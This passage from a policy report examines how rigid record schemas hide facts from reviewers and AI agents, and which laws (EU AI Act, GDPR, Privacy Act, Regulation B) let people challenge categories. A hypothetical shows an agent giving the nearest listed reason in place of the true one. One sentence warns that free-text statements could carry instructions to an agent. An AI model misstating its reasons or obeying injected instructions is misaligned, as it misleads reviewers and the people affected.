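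By September 2025 CalGang had shrunk to 9,948 records. The audit explains at most part of the decline, because removals had exceeded additions since 2011 and the state also deletes an agency's data when that agency stops participating.

### Would reviewers notice more?

None of these reviews measured whether overseers noticed more afterwards. The number of people deleted from CalGang or the Gangs Matrix shows that the police had listed many people without good reason, but not whether an officer looking at a remaining record is now more likely to ask what it leaves out. Yang and colleagues were trying to improve training data and had no reviewers to test.

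A controlled test would not be hard to run. The safety agency could audit its schema, build a revised screen with the fields and links the auditors recommended, and randomly assign reviewers to the old screen or the new one. Both groups would review the same planted omissions and matching ordinary cases. If reviewers caught 10% of the omissions with the old screen and 30% with the new one, the agency would need about 62 planted cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each reviewer handled several of them.

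The planted cases would have to include facts the auditors had not found. If the auditors recommend a nursery field and the test consists of nurseries, the new screen will do well. A harder test would use buildings chosen by someone who had not seen the audit, such as a retired fire inspector who remembers unusual tenants.

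## Can regulators and the people recorded challenge the categories themselves?

Suppose the manager of the nursery at 14 Mill Lane learns how the city ranks buildings for inspection, and wants the ranking to account for the children. She needs the city to add a field. Correcting the tax office's record would not help, because "industrial" is correct under the tax rules and the record contains nothing about her nursery to correct. Most laws on records only give people rights over the entries. Some laws let regulators examine the design choices behind a system, and a few restrict how an organisation may use a fixed list of values.

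### What the EU AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay was partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply. Before the postponement, European standards bodies were drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

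Four of the postponed duties could expose a bad schema.

| Duty | What it requires | What it could reveal in a case like Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data governance | Developers look for gaps in their training and test data, and state what they assume the data measures | "Industrial" measures a tax rate, not fire risk |
| Article 11, technical documentation | Developers describe their design choices and where the data came from | The tax office drew up the list of uses |
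| Article 12, logs | The system automatically records events that help people spot risks | Which records the agent read |
| Article 14, human oversight | Reviewers can understand the system's limitations and override it | The record does not show who is in the building |

What Article 10 requires depends partly on what counts as a "gap" in the data. On a narrow reading, a developer checks whether the data has enough examples of each kind of case, such as enough buildings from every district. On a broad reading, the developer also checks whether the data has a place to record every important fact. The duty to state what the data is supposed to measure supports the broad reading, because a developer could not honestly state that a three-value tax list measures danger to children.

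However, Article 10 covers the data used to develop a system, and an agency that connects a bought language model to its own records might not train anything. Article 26 separately requires an organisation that controls the records a working system reads (its input data) to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is probably the Act's best basis for challenging a schema, because a regulator could argue that tax categories are not relevant enough to fire safety.

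Article 12 mostly leaves the contents of the log open. It sets specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the database searched and the people who verified the match. The article doesn't require a log to record that a menu lacked the value an agent needed. Article 14 is more promising because it covers a system's limitations, and a missing field is one of them. A developer could comply by putting a plain warning about the missing field on the reviewer's screen.

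The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a targeting system like Maven even if a European army used it. A system that ranks buildings for fire inspection is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk systems. Where the Act does apply, the technical documentation goes to regulators, not the public. But anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the regulator, including people who do not appear in the data.

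### Adding a statement to your own record

People who do appear in a record have a more direct right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate personal data corrected and to have incomplete data completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement". Completeness depends on what the organisation uses the data for, so a record that is complete for setting taxes could be incomplete for deciding who gets a benefit.

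Because a supplementary statement is free text, it can hold a fact that the schema has no field for. Suppose a European benefits agency averaged annual income as Australia did under Robodebt. A claimant who earned €26,000 before losing a job in June could not call the annual total inaccurate, but could add the statement "I earned all of this before I claimed". That sentence would settle the case if a person read it, but the averaging formula has inputs only for the total and the number of fortnights, so it would calculate the same false debt.

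Article 16 does not say that software must take the statement into account. An AI agent receives the statement only if whoever chose the properties its tools return included it. The agency could add the text to the agent's input, and a current model could probably interpret it, but the agency would have to stop people from using the statement to give the agent instructions. A simpler safeguard would be to add a field that flags records with a statement, so that those cases go to a person.

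Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to argue that a reviewer's approval takes its decisions outside the article. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

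In 2025 the same court ruled in the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The judgment, which BAILII publishes, quotes the GDPR's preamble on the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". The court held that the company must explain how it actually used the customer's data, and suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation helps someone whose data contains an error, but it covers only the fields the system has, so it would not reveal that a field is missing. The customer could learn, for example, that a higher income would have helped, but not that the form should have had a place for the reason their income dropped.

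The US Privacy Act of 1974 gives people a similar right over records held by federal agencies. A person can ask an agency to amend a record that is inaccurate, irrelevant, out of date or incomplete. If the agency refuses, the person can file a statement of disagreement. The agency must then mark the disputed part and include the statement whenever it discloses that part. The statement would help the next official who reads the file, but the Act, like Article 16, doesn't require a computer program to use it.

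The Act covers only US citizens and permanent residents, so Rahinah Ibrahim, the student whom the FBI put on the no-fly list by mistake, would not have qualified. The CIA and agencies that mainly enforce criminal law can also exempt their systems from the Act's rights to see and amend records. Other agencies can exempt classified files and some investigative ones. Europe's separate data protection rules for police forces include a right to add a statement, but governments can restrict it.

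However, the Privacy Act also has a rule that applies to the schema. Before an agency starts using a new system of records, it must publish the categories of people and records the system covers and give the public at least 30 days to comment on its intended uses. Even the CIA cannot exempt itself from publishing those categories. A court relied partly on this notice requirement when it ruled against the new SAVE citizenship checks. The published categories are usually broad, though, such as "employment history", so a reader would not learn from them that a citizenship code has no date.

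These correction rights belong only to people who already have a record. The children at Mill Lane have no record in the tax office's database, so their parents have nothing to correct.

### When the true reason isn't on the list

American credit law has unusually direct rules on fixed lists. A lender that refuses someone a loan must usually give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons and a space for other reasons.

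The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this rule to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). If the true reason isn't on the checklist, the lender must change the form or tick "other" and explain. In one of the circular's examples, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession. A notice that gave the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income.

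A lender would break Regulation B if its agent picked the nearest listed reason, as the agent at Mill Lane did with "overdue inspection". The CFPB's remedy is an "other, explain" option, which would also have helped at Mill Lane.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gives general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, without criticising this circular. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed it as withdrawn in April 2026. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that a new "Circular 2026-03" restated lenders' duties in May 2026. Liput's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, so this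 may be a mix-up.

The underlying duty applies either way. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or its official interpretations (NCLC 2025). Under Regulation B's appendix, a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". An amended Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*, and the copy that CustomsMobile checked on 24 August still contained that sentence. The main change is in enforcement. The CFPB said it would give low priority to pursuing companies that ignored the withdrawn guidance, which leaves more of the enforcement to other regulators and to borrowers who sue.

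The industry had objected to the circular, but mostly on other points. The American Bankers Association complained that the CFPB had not consulted banks, but accepted that banks can't use listed reasons that are inaccurate. *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), an article by the law firm Covington, went further, arguing that the circular conflicted with the law. That argument is hard to defend for the closest-factor rule, which was already in the regulation. It is more plausible for some of the circular's examples, such as the advice that "purchasing history" is too vague and that a lender may need to name the kind of shop.

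The duty covers only the factors the lender considered. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant for "length of employment", and the applicant had left work for two years to care for a parent. The reason is accurate and the lender's form has no field for caring, but the applicant now knows what to dispute. If the lender considered credit history, Regulation B also requires it to consider, on request, information suggesting that the history misrepresents the applicant's creditworthiness. This goes further than the GDPR's supplementary statement because the lender has to take the information into account when deciding. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to add a field, though, so the next applicant who has been a carer has to make the same argument.

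*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Applicants are well placed to notice a missing fact about their own lives, and a regulator who collected their complaints could find out which fields are most often missing from lenders' records.

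### How the United States changed its race and ethnicity categories

Governments sometimes let the public help revise a schema. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the minimum categories that federal agencies use for race and ethnicity. It issued them in 1977 and revised them only once, in 1997, before it announced further changes (OMB, 2024).

The old standard had two problems that this kind of audit is good at finding. It merged people of Middle Eastern or North African origin into the White category. It also asked about Hispanic ethnicity and race separately, and many Hispanic people did not see themselves in the race list. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were counted only as "Some Other Race". OMB treated the growing number of such answers as a main sign that the categories no longer fitted.

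The formal review began in June 2022. Staff from 35 federal agencies drafted the proposals, which were open to public comment from 27 January to 27 April 2023 and drew more than 20,000 comments. The staff also held 94 half-hour listening sessions, and about 3,350 people joined three online town halls. OMB consulted tribal leaders separately.

Most commenters supported a single combined question and a new Middle Eastern or North African category, and OMB adopted both. The reviewers also relied on an experiment from 2015, in which the Census Bureau tried different questions on a sample of 1.2 million homes and reinterviewed about 75,000 of the respondents. The tests sometimes contradicted what commenters or officials expected:

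- Some commenters wanted the new category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people. Most people who identified with those groups had not chosen it when the test offered it.
- Some feared that a combined question would undercount Afro-Latinos. The 2015 test found no significant difference. In later interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had ticked both that and "Black or African American" when they signed up.
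- The staff proposed adding the note "you may report more than one group". In a late test, the note considerably *reduced* the number of people who reported more than one, so OMB dropped it.

A panel of experts could easily have approved that note, because reviewing the wording would not have revealed the problem. Most public comments would not have revealed it either, since people struggle to predict how they would fill in a form they haven't seen.

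The review took 21 months, but most of the work happened outside that period. The 1997 revision had listed the Middle Eastern category as a topic for research. A second group studied the standards from 2014 to 2018, and OMB put its proposals out for comment in March 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. Although the process was open and well funded, the category was not approved until 2024, 27 years after the gap was named, and agencies have until March 2029 to change their existing forms.

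### Changing categories inside a contracted platform

A schema change on a commercial platform can be much quicker. In software such as Palantir's Foundry, a builder with the customer's permission could add a property or a permitted value in an afternoon. That speed would help at Mill Lane, where somebody could create the Occupancy type before the next round of inspections. The speed is more worrying if the new value is "suspected gang associate". The people recorded take no part in the change unless the customer involves them.

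Public notice rules may not cover such a change either. US agencies generally need OMB's approval, which involves a public comment period, before they put a new set of questions to the public. An agency that derives a new category from data it already holds may not need this approval, because it isn't asking the public anything.

The question became more pressing in May 2025, when the *New York Times* reported on Palantir's role in combining data across federal agencies. *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the company should carry out *human-rights due diligence*, which means looking for harms its products might cause, acting to prevent them, and reporting the results. The centre wants Palantir to assess the risks before and during each government contract, and to publish its assessments as far as secrecy permits.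 It also wants the company to monitor how customers use the software, and to sign contracts that state which uses are allowed and let it end the contract after misuse.

In a 2020 blog post that the centre quotes, Palantir says, "We act as a data processor, not a data controller". Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. On this view, the government customer decides what to do with the data, and a person who wants a correction should ask the customer.

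There is a good argument for that position. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and many people would be uneasy if a company could overrule an elected government's decisions about what to record. But the centre points out that Palantir's human rights policy endorses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should address harms linked to their products. Palantir still has that commitment when it acts as a processor under data protection law. It also advises its customers on schema design, including which columns to leave out, so it has some influence over what reviewers see.

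None of the centre's four proposals mentions categories. Due diligence could cover them with little extra work if each assessment listed the entity types and permitted values that apply to people, and checked whether a record could hold evidence in someone's favour. That check would have exposed CalGang's one-sided criteria. The contract could require the customer to repeat the check whenever it added a category.

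### Objections to opening up the schema

Companies may object that their categories are trade secrets. A lender that has found an unusual predictor of repayment would not want rivals to see it in a list of fields. Trade secrets were also at issue in the Austrian credit case, as the adviser's opinion on BAILII shows. The court's solution was for the company to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same arrangement would work for a schema if the regulator has staff who know what to look for. It would help less with finding missing fields, because the people most likely to notice them would not see the list.

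The security services have a stronger case for secrecy, since a new field can reveal a new source of intelligence. But many fields reveal very little, and nobody would learn much about American surveillance by knowing that a target database can record a school. NYU Stern's centre suggests disclosing general categories of use and keeping the rest classified. The Privacy Act already requires something similar of exempt systems.

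A more ordinary obstacle is the work of changing existing systems. The staff from the 35 agencies had recommended a four-year deadline for adopting the new race and ethnicity standards, but after agencies gave their views, OMB allowed five years. Programs that share data with other agencies, or get it from outside government, may need longer than a survey that can just print a new form. Agencies were also supposed to publish plans for the change within 18 months, by September 2025. That deadline was first extended to March 2026, and OMB (2026) then moved it to March 2027.

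Changing a category can also make old and new figures impossible to compare. Suppose a clinic records 800 patients as White under the old standard. Under the new one, it records 760 of them as White and 40 as Middle Eastern or North African. A chart of White patients would show a 5% drop although nobody had left. Statisticians deal with this by *bridging*, for example by asking a sample of people both versions of the question and using the answers to convert the old figures. Bridging works for totals, but a reviewer can't use it to identify which of the 800 old records belong to the 40 Middle Eastern or North African patients.

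OMB had little choice about this, because it was splitting a category that agencies already used. The city can avoid the problem at Mill Lane by leaving the "use" field alone and recording the occupants in a new field. The tax figures would stay comparable, and a blank in the new field would show that nobody has checked yet. Adding "mixed" to the tax office's list would change what "industrial" means, so a reviewer would need a record's date to know which meaning applied.
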